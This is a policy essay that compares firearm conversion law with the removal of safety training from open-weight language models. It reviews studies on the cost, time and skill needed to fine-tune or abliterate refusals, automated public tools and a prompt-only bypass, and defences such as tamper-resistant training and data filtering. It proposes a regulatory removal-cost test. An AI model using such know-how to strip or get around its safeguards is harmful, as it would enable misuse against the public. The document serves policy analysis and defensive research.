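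The burden of proof also differs between jurisdictions. In a British prosecution, the state has to prove that the gun is readily convertible. The owner then has a defence if they can show that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect it. That is reasonably fair to someone who bought a blank firer in 2023, but it gives little help to someone who kept one after a national amnesty. In Canada, Lechasseur brought the appeal, and his own opinion did not outweigh an expert's. The EU directive leaves the checking to governments, although a required test mark like Germany's in effect makes the maker satisfy an examiner before selling freely. California's legislature made most of the judgment itself by naming the trigger bar, so there is less to prove about a particular pistol.

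A regulator that wants to keep up with better conversion methods has to decide who bears the burden when a product's legal status changes. In Britain, owners bore it. They lost guns they had bought in good faith and risked prison if they didn't hear about the change. Owners surrendered 4,336 guns, but the police gave no figure for how many remain in circulation, so it is hard to tell how well the amnesties worked. Under Canada's flexible wording, an owner could face the same loss and risk without any announcement. California put the burden on dealers and makers and left existing pistols alone, which is gentler on owners but leaves every Glock already in the state as easy to convert as before.

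Under the EU directive, exempt devices must comply "at all times", so a device that people learn to convert with ordinary tools in 2027 would presumably stop being exempt, even if its maker had passed every check in 2020. But the directive contains no procedure for recalling devices or warning their owners.

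## What does it cost to remove an open model's safeguards?

Removing the safeguards from a model with up to about 70 billion parameters has cost less than $200 since 2023, and only a few dollars of computing since 2024. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) By 2026, free software automated most of the process. The largest open models have a trillion parameters or more. Removing their safeguards takes rented machines and more expertise, and the results are less consistent.

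A regulator who wanted to specify the tools and skill in advance, as Britain does for guns, would need figures like these. But they don't all measure the same thing. Some researchers counted only the cost of renting a computer chip, while others included the cost of preparing training examples. The researchers also used different methods to decide whether a model had refused.

### From $200 to a few dollars

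The 2023 figure comes from Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish's paper *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and one model from the French company Mistral. They used a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run AI models. The $200 covered renting the chip and generating the training examples.

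Removing the safeguards cut the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals from 744 to 5 on the researchers' own test of 783 harmful questions. On a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the converted model also refused 5. Software counted the refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". For the researchers' own test, a person also read every answer and added any refusals the software had missed. The model kept its general ability, scoring 63 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 62 percent before.

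A year later, Volkov (2024) reported in *Badllama 3* that removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 45 minutes on one GPU and cost less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents, or took half an hour on a free online service. Newer methods cut the times to 30 minutes for the larger version and one minute for the smaller.

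Volkov's figure, which suggests an eightyfold fall in price, covers only computing and leaves out the cost of producing training examples. He reused examples from earlier projects, including Lermen and colleagues'. Neither team published its examples, so anyone else would have had to make a new set. That obstacle had shrunk by July 2025, when researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI published *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They converted Llama 3 models with only 51 examples, and also used abliteration, which needs no further training.

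### The price of starting from a base model

Someone who wants a chat model without refusals can also start with a base model, which has learned from a mass of text but not yet from examples of following instructions, and teach it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the computing time this takes with the time needed to remove a chat model's safeguards, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour).

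Removing the safeguards took the researchers between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Five earlier teams had needed between 0.38 and 1.08. Teaching a base model to follow instructions took far more computing in the three published projects the researchers list: 500 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,024 for one with 7 billion and 2,560 for one with 13 billion.

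Volkov's figure of $2.50 for 45 minutes implies a price of at most about $3.33 per GPU-hour. At that price, the removals cost between $3.33 and about $6, and the instruction training cost between about $1,700 and $8,500. Feng and colleagues estimate that instruction training cost roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much as removal, based on their slowest removal and the least and most expensive instruction training. The lower figure is fairer because both models have 8 billion parameters, whereas the upper figure uses an instruction-trained model with 13 billion.

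The true ratio is probably somewhat smaller, because the removals ran on newer chips that usually cost more to rent. If those chips cost twice as much per hour, the slowest removal would cost about $12 and the ratio would halve, but removal would still be more than a hundred times cheaper.

Refusal training protects less when a developer publishes the base model along with the finished one. Someone with a couple of thousand dollars and a large set of ordinary training examples can train the base model themselves and avoid the refusals. The result would lack whatever else the developer's finishing work had taught the model, so it would probably be a worse product than the finished model with its refusals removed.

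These low prices apply to capable users. Feng and colleagues describe an attacker who may be proficient in machine learning and can choose and adapt training methods. Lermen and Volkov were specialists too. We can't tell much from a $6 computing bill about whether an ordinary person could remove the safeguards.

### Ten minutes with a free tool

Better evidence about the skill required came in May 2026, when the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice tested some altered models. According to The Irish Times, which carried the story, the Financial Times used a free public tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, "without any specialist hardware". The converted model then answered questions that the original had refused.

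The ten-minute figure applies only to the Meta model. The journalists also reported harmful answers from an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, but did not say how long the alteration took. The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told them that he had converted the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and Meta declined to comment.

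This is the closest AI equivalent of ATF's 21-minute test of the Polymer80 kit. But it was only one conversion of one model, and the newspaper didn't report a refusal rate or measure how much of the model's ability remained. Llama 3.3's safeguards were also fairly weak. When the FAR.AI researchers tested the Llama 3 family in 2025, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other models did, even before anyone had altered its safeguards.

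Noam Schwartz, who runs the safety-testing company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards was once a job for a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it, Michigan Public reported. Schwartz has some interest in the problem looking large, since his company sells safety testing. His claim is plausible for small models but hard to believe for large ones, because Lermen and colleagues calculated that even a heavily compressed 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of GPU memory, far more than a cheap laptop has. He seems to be right that the work no longer takes an expert, since NPR found that a user of Weidmann's tool has to type only two lines of instructions.

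Many users can download a model that someone else has already altered, without spending any money or effort on removing the safeguards themselves. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his tool and that users had downloaded them 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and the second may count the same person more than once, but NPR's count of over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face makes the first believable. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium that the US government supports, told NPR that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those converted in other ways.

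### Are newer models harder to convert?

Developers might have made their models' refusals harder to remove since 2024. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this by comparing five pairs of older and newer models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. He ran each model on a single GPU and let an automated tool make 100 attempts with each removal method. He then sent 972 harmful requests to the modified models, and a separate AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

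The table gives the share of requests that each model refused before removal, and after the most effective of the main methods he tried.

| Pair | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, about 30 billion parameters | 77% to 4% | 90% to 14% |
| Gemma, about 30 billion | 88% to 27% | 89% to 1% |
| OLMo, 32 billion | 83% to 4% | 84% to 11% |
| Mistral Small, about 23 billion | 56% to 4% | 74% to 4% |
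| Small Qwen, 4 to 7 billion | 72% to 5% | 89% to 18% |

The newer model kept more of its refusals in three pairs, but the newer Gemma lost nearly all of them. The differences in the table may be partly due to chance. When Young repeated the small Qwen runs with a different random start, the refusal rates typically changed by about 9 points, and at most by 25.

Other people had also removed the safeguards more thoroughly than he did. A public version of the newer Qwen model refused 1.4 percent of the requests, compared with 14 percent for his best version, and a public version of the newer OLMo model refused 0.7 percent, compared with 11 percent for his. Both kept their general abilities to within a percentage point on average. A careful laboratory result is therefore only an upper limit on the cost of removing a model's safeguards, and an anonymous upload can quickly lower that figure.

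Measured refusal rates are less reliable than they look. Young compared the AI judge with the simpler method of searching for stock phrases. The two methods agreed on average, but on a typical converted model they differed by 7 percentage points, with neither consistently higher. No person checked which was right. The same model could therefore pass or fail a legal threshold of, say, 10 percent refusals depending on which method was used.

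### The largest models

Removing the safeguards from the very largest models is less certain to work, and a poorly executed attempt can make the model worse at everything. Most of the low-cost results above come from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, while a leading open model may have more than ten times as many.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested one standard method for removing refusals on 24 open models, ranging in size from 0.6 billion parameters to about a trillion (Moonshot's Kimi K2). The researchers work for Cracken AI, a security company that wants models that will help with authorised hacking, so they tried to remove only the refusals about hacking.

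A model's size was a poor predictor of how much its refusal rate fell. Kimi K2's rate fell by 23 percentage points overall, while that of Mistral Large, a model about an eighth as big, didn't fall at all. Among much smaller models, the rate fell by 39 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 1 point for the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers thought the kind of safety training a developer had used mattered more than the number of parameters.

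On the company's own questions, Kimi K2 refused every hacking request before it was altered and 7 percent afterward. On a set drawn from public benchmarks, its refusal rate fell only from 88 percent to 51 percent. The researchers say this is likely because the altered model complied more readily the more a request resembled the examples they had used to find its refusals. They scored both tests by searching for refusal phrases.

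This supports the view that removing safeguards from frontier models is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the largest models are safe from it. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can convert models that resisted their method. Those tools remove refusals on every subject, but someone with bad intentions is unlikely to mind. They also mention public versions of Kimi K2 that refuse 0 to 20 percent of requests in each category.

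Money isn't the main barrier at this size either. The whole project used about 600 GPU-hours, including the tests on all 24 models. At $3.33 an hour, that comes to about $2,000, or perhaps twice as much for the newer chips the team used. But Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes, so the researchers used a machine with eight GPUs, which would cost at least $27 an hour to rent at the same rate. They also had to write software to alter the files piece by piece, because the model was too big to load in the usual way.

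The FAR.AI team had the same difficulty with a smaller model. Its toolkit could convert models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight GPUs. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers had to write separate code and work on a compressed copy, and they couldn't use abliteration on it. A beginner could not have solved that problem by spending a few hundred dollars more on computing. But software tends to spread, and a public tool that handled trillion-parameter models would remove most of the need for skill.

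| Test | Largest model | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | 70 billion parameters | One GPU | Under $200, with training examples |
| Volkov, 2024 | 70 billion | One GPU for 45 minutes | Under $2.50, without examples |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 8 billion | 1.83 GPU-hours | About $6 at $3.33 an hour |
| Financial Times test in The Irish Times, 2026 | 70 billion | Under 10 minutes, no specialist hardware | Not stated |
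| Hadetskyi and colleagues, 2026 | About 1 trillion | About 600 GPU-hours for 24 models | About $2,000 in all at $3.33 an hour |

Kimi K2 is the largest model converted in these studies, and Moonshot has since announced bigger ones. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that they had raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3 percent to as much as 99.4 percent without changing its weights. Where this is possible, a malicious user has little reason to pay for a conversion, and a high removal cost would falsely reassure a regulator.

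### How much ability survives

The early studies found almost no loss of ability, but they relied heavily on multiple-choice exams, which can miss a decline in the quality of written answers. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuning away the refusals barely changed the Llama models' multiple-choice scores. But the quality of the same models' written answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, as graded by another AI model, fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in the bigger models. Removing the refusals by abliteration instead did no noticeable damage.

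The damage is clearer in mathematics. Feng and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 89 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems. After they trained it on examples of harmful answers, it solved 50 percent, or 35 percent with more aggressive training that removed more refusals. Training that instead rewarded the model for complying left it at 88 percent and made it more compliant as well.

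Young's results are milder. Across his 42 main conversions, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. One extra variant of the newer Gemma model, however, lost 21 points on average and 53 on one of the coding tests. Young accepted a version only if it began its answers to harmless requests much as the original did, and this variant met that condition.

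For the largest models, Hadetskyi and colleagues found a maximum loss of 2.8 points on MMLU, in a model with 671 billion parameters. The other 23 models changed by 0.6 points or less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that removing safeguards from large models usually degrades them, because MMLU is the kind of multiple-choice exam that failed to detect the damage in the Llama models. A converted model could pass it and still write broken code or fail at long tasks.

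Removing a model's safeguards usually preserves most of its ability if done well, but a poor conversion can ruin that ability and costs about the same. Doing it well requires choosing a suitable method and checking the result, which takes some knowledge or a tool that does both automatically.

### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

Removing a model's safeguards changes which requests it will answer but adds no new knowledge or skills, so the danger of a converted model depends on those its developer left in the weights.

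The FAR.AI researchers tried to measure the model's willingness to help and its knowledge separately. To test willingness, they wrote 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, and used an AI grader to check whether the model complied. To test knowledge, they used a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless facts. They multiplied the two scores to get a rough index of what they call effective dangerous capability.

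In biology, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, answered about 55 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, and the largest answered about 85 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed those figures, but it raised compliance from under 5 percent in most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. At those rates, the index for the largest model would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81, while the smallest would reach only 0.52. The gap between the released and converted versions widens as models grow because larger models answer more of the questions correctly.

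The index is crude. A model with no relevant knowledge would get a quarter of the four-option knowledge questions right by guessing, so with 95 percent compliance it would still score 0.24. A model that can supply a fact about a pathogen also can't necessarily guide somebody through a laboratory procedure. The researchers acknowledge that the index is a proxy, which they use partly because publishing a realistic test with correct answers would be dangerous. The general pattern is still convincing. Tests of the released versions would have rated a model with extensive knowledge and one with fairly little as about equally harmless.

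Some apparent gains in a model's dangerous ability only reflect fewer refusals. Feng and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking so that each stated a malicious purpose. Their Qwen model answered 15 percent correctly before its safeguards were removed and 55 percent after. Since guessing would normally score about 25 percent, the original model was probably refusing to answer some questions it could have got right.

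A model that complies with a harmful request doesn't always give useful help. In Young's main tests, a second AI judge rated only 75 percent of the answers that weren't refusals as harmful. He also cites a study in which removing a model's safeguards raised its unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent but barely improved its performance on security tasks, where its score rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Those skills would give a good start to anyone who wanted to train hacking knowledge back into the model.

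The cost of giving a model extra training in a field such as biology is far less clear than the cost of removing its refusals. OpenAI's researchers assumed a multimillion-dollar computing budget when they trained gpt-oss further in biology, but this was a generous estimate of what a skilled attacker could spend, and they did not measure the minimum needed.

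## Can developers make removal hard, and can anyone measure how hard?

Developers have two main ways to make safeguard removal harder or less rewarding. They can train a model to keep refusing dangerous requests after someone changes its weights, or they can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that removing the safeguards unlocks less. Filtering the data has worked better in tests, though a re-test in October 2026 weakened the evidence for it. The difficulty of removal is hard to measure because a test can prove that a model is easy to convert but not that it is hard to convert.

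### Training refusals to last

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed a training method called TAR. The developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse afterward. The paper reported far more robust safeguards than those from earlier methods.

In other defences, the developer tries to train the model so that harmful fine-tuning also wrecks its ordinary abilities, leaving the attacker with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) surveyed fifteen recent defences and classed three as this self-destructing kind and twelve as attempts to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. It found that many published defences fail against simple attacks.

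*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with published defences built in, against nine kinds of tampering. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack that left most of its general ability intact. Few developers would accept TAR, one of the defences, because it lowered the highest score by only 0.12 and the defended model scored only about 18 percent on a general exam, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended version.

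Some results are more encouraging. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that kept its lead over rival methods as the attack went on longer, at least on a fixed set of examples. But its developers ran the test themselves, and outsiders usually get worse results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Outside testers have found that the best methods last for only several hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The gap is somewhat smaller than it sounds, since a step usually covers several examples.

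### Leaving less to unlock

The best-known test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed.

Their software first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from papers on dangerous biology. The strong version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. A weaker version used a second AI model to recheck flagged documents in the final stage of training and restore the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

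The researchers measured what the models had learned with a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons. The facts are fairly harmless in themselves. On the standard version of the test, a model could score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, when random guessing would score 25, so the researchers dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the answer choices alone, without the question.

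The researchers then attacked their own models, fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on roughly 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the comparison models.

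O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool supplied it in the prompt. A further safeguard reduced this problem, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They also acknowledge that the models were weak for their size and that the tests covered one subject.

Filtering also seems to work only on knowledge. It doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. A filtered model therefore still needs refusal training. People can probably remove that training as easily as from any other model, but the resulting model would have less dangerous knowledge. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology because, as Casper and colleagues note, offensive and defensive skills are closely linked. They also report that one attempt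 at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still cited the tenfold advantage. Two months later, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the same models. In an ordinary attack, the strongly filtered model reached 58.5 percent accuracy on the questions used to train it, while the unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent. An easy change to the attack raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3 percent, eliminating the gap.

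Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance, but their figures support a milder conclusion. On questions held back from training, the filtered model still trailed by 6 points after the improved attack, compared with about 15 points before. They also ran each attack only three times, for 293 steps rather than 10,000. The re-test does show that much of the apparent resistance depended on the testers' choice of attack.

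Other researchers have tried to improve on filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer unwanted knowledge into particular weights, which the developer then deletes. Attackers needed about as many steps to undo this as to undo strict filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and phrases works better than removing whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, relearning medicine took 13 times as much text after word-and-phrase filtering as after "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose a subject. After whole-document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reports.

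Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models *against* medical text at regular intervals during main training. In a model with about a billion parameters, recovering the missing knowledge then took 2.09 million tokens of text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used in the model's main training, and every model in the study recovered the missing knowledge.

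### An exact definition

Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, the useful question is how much work that takes, and a regulator needs to define this precisely enough to test.

A model's removal cost is the least cost at which any known procedure produces a version that scores at least a set level on a test of harmful capability and keeps at least a set share of the original's general ability. In symbols:

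R(M) = the smallest c(p) for which H(p(M)) ≥ h and G(p(M)) ≥ k × G(M)

M is the released model, p is any procedure known at the time, and p(M) is the version of M that p produces. H is the score on the harmful-capability test, G is the score on a test of general ability, and c(p) is the cost of the procedure. The regulator chooses both tests, the level h, the share k and how to count costs. If no known procedure meets both conditions, the removal cost counts as infinite until one does.

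Raising the harmful-capability level, h, makes fewer models count as convertible. On a four-option test, setting h at 30 percent would include models that do barely better than guessing, while setting it at 95 percent might exclude a model that could help a competent criminal. If the released model already reaches h, its removal cost is zero, which is correct for a model without working safeguards.

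The choice of test matters as much as the level. If someone has stripped the refusals from a model trained on filtered data for a few dollars, the model looks fully converted when H counts only how often it complies, but when H measures correct answers, it may not count as converted until someone also teaches it the missing subject.

**The share of ability kept, k,** is the minimum fraction of its general exam score that a converted model must retain. Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 10 percent, which corresponds to a k of 0.9. When they allowed a 20 percent loss, they got higher harmfulness scores, especially from two small Qwen models. With no limit, their most harmful version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59 percent on the exam to 18 percent. A low k therefore labels a model as convertible even if the converted version is too damaged for anyone to want.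 A k very close to 1 lets a model pass just because its converted version is slightly less capable. Whether a self-destructing defence passes depends entirely on k, because the harmful score can rise as long as general ability falls below the limit first.

The cost of an attack, c, includes computing and training text. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At $3.33 per GPU-hour, the price implied by the 2024 work on Llama 3, that is about $113, or perhaps double on their newer chips. The filtered models substantially resisted the longest attack in the study, but that attack used very little computing. The researchers concede that a longer attack would add little expense, and they expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text. The research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and the researchers suggest that an attacker's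 own collection could cost tens of thousands.

With a limit of $1,000, a filtered model could fail if the regulator counts only the cost of computing and pass if it also counts the cost of data. Once somebody publishes a suitable dataset, the data cost disappears for everyone else. Skill is harder to price. A regulator could count an expert's time at market rates, but that wouldn't reflect the difficulty for a person who knows no such expert and can't safely hire one.

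The removal cost depends on the known procedures, p. At constant prices, a new procedure can only lower the cost or leave it unchanged. A tester who tries only one kind of attack may therefore greatly overestimate it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) recommends testing defences against a wider range of attacks than developers have usually tried.

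### Success proves more than failure

If a tester produces a converted model for $500, removal costs at most $500, and no later test can raise that limit. A failed $500 attempt shows only that the testers couldn't do it within their budget using the methods and settings they tried. Removal might still cost only $50.

The same logic applies to ATF's demonstration builds. When a first-time builder finished the Polymer80 kit in 21 minutes, that proved 21 minutes could be enough. If the builder had given up after an hour, ATF would have learned little about whether someone with a better instructional video could finish it. In the M14 cases, an owner's expert estimated up to six hours for work that ATF had timed at 45 minutes, but that estimate didn't show that the work couldn't be done faster.

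OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is probably the best-funded failed attempt to make an open model dangerous. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even OpenAI's "field-leading" training methods did not bring the model to the "High" danger level. This is good evidence about what most attackers could have done in August 2025, since few had better tools than OpenAI, but weaker evidence about attackers with 2026 methods. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, and that other attacks would probably work better.

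Cryptographers have long faced this asymmetry. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring the security of ciphers, treats the effort required by the best known attack as an upper limit on a cipher's true security, which can only fall as knowledge of attacks grows. For nearly all ciphers in use, the minimum effort that anyone can prove an attack requires is far below the security claimed. People trust a cipher mainly because many capable attackers have tried for years to break it and failed. An open model has not been through this kind of testing when its developer publishes it.

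A mathematical guarantee would remove the asymmetry, but nobody has one for a large language model. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a guarantee against one specified attack from a guarantee against every attack in a family. Only the broader kind would help much here, because attackers choose their own methods. Rosati and colleagues also proved that removing information about a task isn't enough to provide a guarantee, by constructing a very simple model that contained no such information and still learned the task in a single training step. Real filtered models may be much slower to recover, but a developer that proves it deleted the data still has to test the model.

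### The same model at two budgets

Suppose a regulator sets h at 60 percent on a test of hazardous biology and k at 90 percent. A developer submits a model trained on filtered data and given ordinary refusal training. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Spending | Harmful-capability score | General ability kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, small budget | $1,000 | 48% | 97% | Passes |
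| March, large budget | $20,000 | 63% | 94% | Fails |
| September, cheaper method | $800 | 61% | 93% | Fails |

With $1,000, the testers easily remove the refusals but can't teach the model enough biology. One attempt reaches 62 percent, but it doesn't count because the model keeps only 70 percent of its general ability, which is below k. If k were 70 percent, the model would have failed at $1,000.

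With $20,000, the testers can pay a biologist to assemble better training material, and they produce a converted model. Together, the two March results show that removal costs at most $20,000 and that one team couldn't do it for $1,000.

In September somebody publishes a more efficient method, and a new team uses it to convert the model for $800. The published weights haven't changed, but the known removal cost has fallen by a factor of 25, and the model now fails at the budget it passed in March. The March testers made no mistake, but their result was accurate only for a stated budget and date.

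How resistant a real defence appears also depends on the attack budget used to test it. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, and it held one Qwen model's harmfulness score to 0.07, which on its own would suggest that the model was highly resistant. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences they had tuned this way.

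### Who can run the tests?

Anyone can test an open model after its release, but by then the developer can't recall the weights if the result is bad. Before release, testers need the developer to give them the weights or to run the attacks for them. Developers rarely report running such attacks themselves. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from harmful fine-tuning tests done before release. A developer that tests its own model also benefits if the attack fails, which gives it a reason to use a small budget and an unimaginative attack.

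Free software has made the routine part of testing easier. *TamperBench* can run a set of attacks from a single script, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* is also public. Testing still takes many runs, because an attack that fails with one group of settings may succeed with another. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each of nine attacks, or about 360 per model. Most of their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they ran only preliminary tests on two larger ones.

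Far fewer people could test the largest open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, says that fine-tuning them takes considerable computing and expertise. These requirements keep out casual attackers, but they also limit who can check the developer's work. The likely testers are the large developers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in *Deep Ignorance*, and a few well-funded research groups. They would also need biologists or security specialists to write a realistic test of harmful capability.

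Published results are hard to compare and not always repeatable. In O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, filtering withstood 300 million tokens of attack, while in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model it lasted for 0.10 million, a 3,000-fold difference. The studies used different subjects, models and filters, and they also judged failure differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with a quiz, whereas Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. In Rosati and colleagues' ordinary attack, the filtered model averaged 58.5 percent, but its score typically varied by 5 points between runs, so with h at 60 percent the verdict could depend on the random start.

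Rosati and colleagues could challenge *Deep Ignorance* only because its researchers had published their models. OpenAI sensibly kept its maliciously trained versions of gpt-oss private, but this means outsiders can't examine them to judge how good the attempt was. Secrecy matters less when a conversion succeeds, because a regulator can have a second team repeat it under supervision. If it works again at the same price, that price replaces any higher estimate, no matter how many other teams have failed.

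## What would a conversion test for model weights look like?

"Readily convertible" is meaningful only if the law specifies what the object converts into. The Gun Control Act defines this as a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive. For AI, "a model without safeguards" would be too broad, because many such models are harmless. For example, a small model that answers every question about pathogens but gets most of them wrong isn't worth regulating.

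### Defining an unsafe model

An unsafe model is both willing and able to help with something harmful. A regulator could test both at once by setting written questions that state a harmful purpose and having experts score the answers, with refusals scoring zero. A model that reaches a specified threshold score would count as unsafe. The law would have to name the subjects tested, such as biological weapons or hacking, since a model can be dangerous in one and useless in another. The regulator would have to keep the questions private but could publish the threshold and some harmless sample questions.

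The Gun Control Act excludes industrial tools because of their purpose, but purpose is little help with a general-purpose model, which people use for almost everything. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes sorting AI systems into tiers, and a system's purpose can't lower its tier. A system whose capability puts it in the higher tier goes there even if its developer declares it to be for education.

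The pass mark can be fixed, or it can depend on what other models already do. The AI company Thinking Machines used a relative standard for its Inkling models in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that it mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open models pose. That is a reasonable test for a developer to apply to its own model, but as a law it could pass one model and fail an identical one released a year later, and anyone applying it would first have to survey the market. A fixed mark is easier to obey, although somebody has to revise it as society's defences change.

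Tse and colleagues argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower measured score for open models than for closed ones, partly because other people will modify them. This makes sense if the regulator tests the released version. If it tests the converted version, the score already reflects much of that risk, so lowering the threshold too would count some of it twice.

### Unsafe as released, by design or by conversion

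The Gun Control Act covers a weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire. An AI law could likewise cover a published model that reaches the pass mark as released, one that its developer designed to be converted to reach the mark, and one that somebody can readily convert to reach it.

The wording "as released" matters most for base models, which have had no refusal training. Suppose a company publishes a powerful base model with no safeguards, and it scores 70 percent against a pass mark of 60. A law that covered only models "whose safeguards someone can readily remove" would miss it, because there is nothing to remove. The law would then impose duties on a company that spent months on refusal training but not on the one that did none. The formal definition of removal cost avoids this by giving the base model a cost of zero, but it is simpler to cover such models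 expressly. The words "as released" would also cover a finished model whose refusals don't work.

Base models are awkward to test because they continue text and may not answer a question. Putting a few worked examples before the question often helps. For multiple-choice questions, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* takes the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. The same method should work on a model that hasn't learned to answer questions. A base model that needs further training to be useful would have to qualify under the conversion wording.

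"Designed to" should be narrower and cover only design aimed at the harmful result, since developers publish weights partly so that people can adapt them. A developer that trains its model to refuse has not designed an unsafe one, even if it knows that others will remove the refusals. Thinking Machines says openly that refusals can't be a durable safeguard in an open release, and treating that statement as evidence of bad design would discourage companies from making it. The wording should cover a company that publishes a model with superficial refusals and a script for switching them off, then advertises the two together as uncensored. That package would be similar to Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit.

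This wording would probably apply to few models. Most of the difficult cases would turn on "readily".

### Translating the eight factors

ATF's eight factors describe work on a physical object. Most have a measurable counterpart in a model release, but two don't translate well.

| ATF factor | What to measure in a model release | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours from download to a working converted model, on stated hardware | Good |
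| Ease | Share of attempts that succeed | Poor |
| Expertise | Least skilled group of testers that succeeds | Fair |
| Equipment | Number of GPUs and amount of memory needed | Good |
| Parts availability | Whether suitable tools and training examples are public | Good, but changes after release |
| Expense | Price of computing and data | Good |
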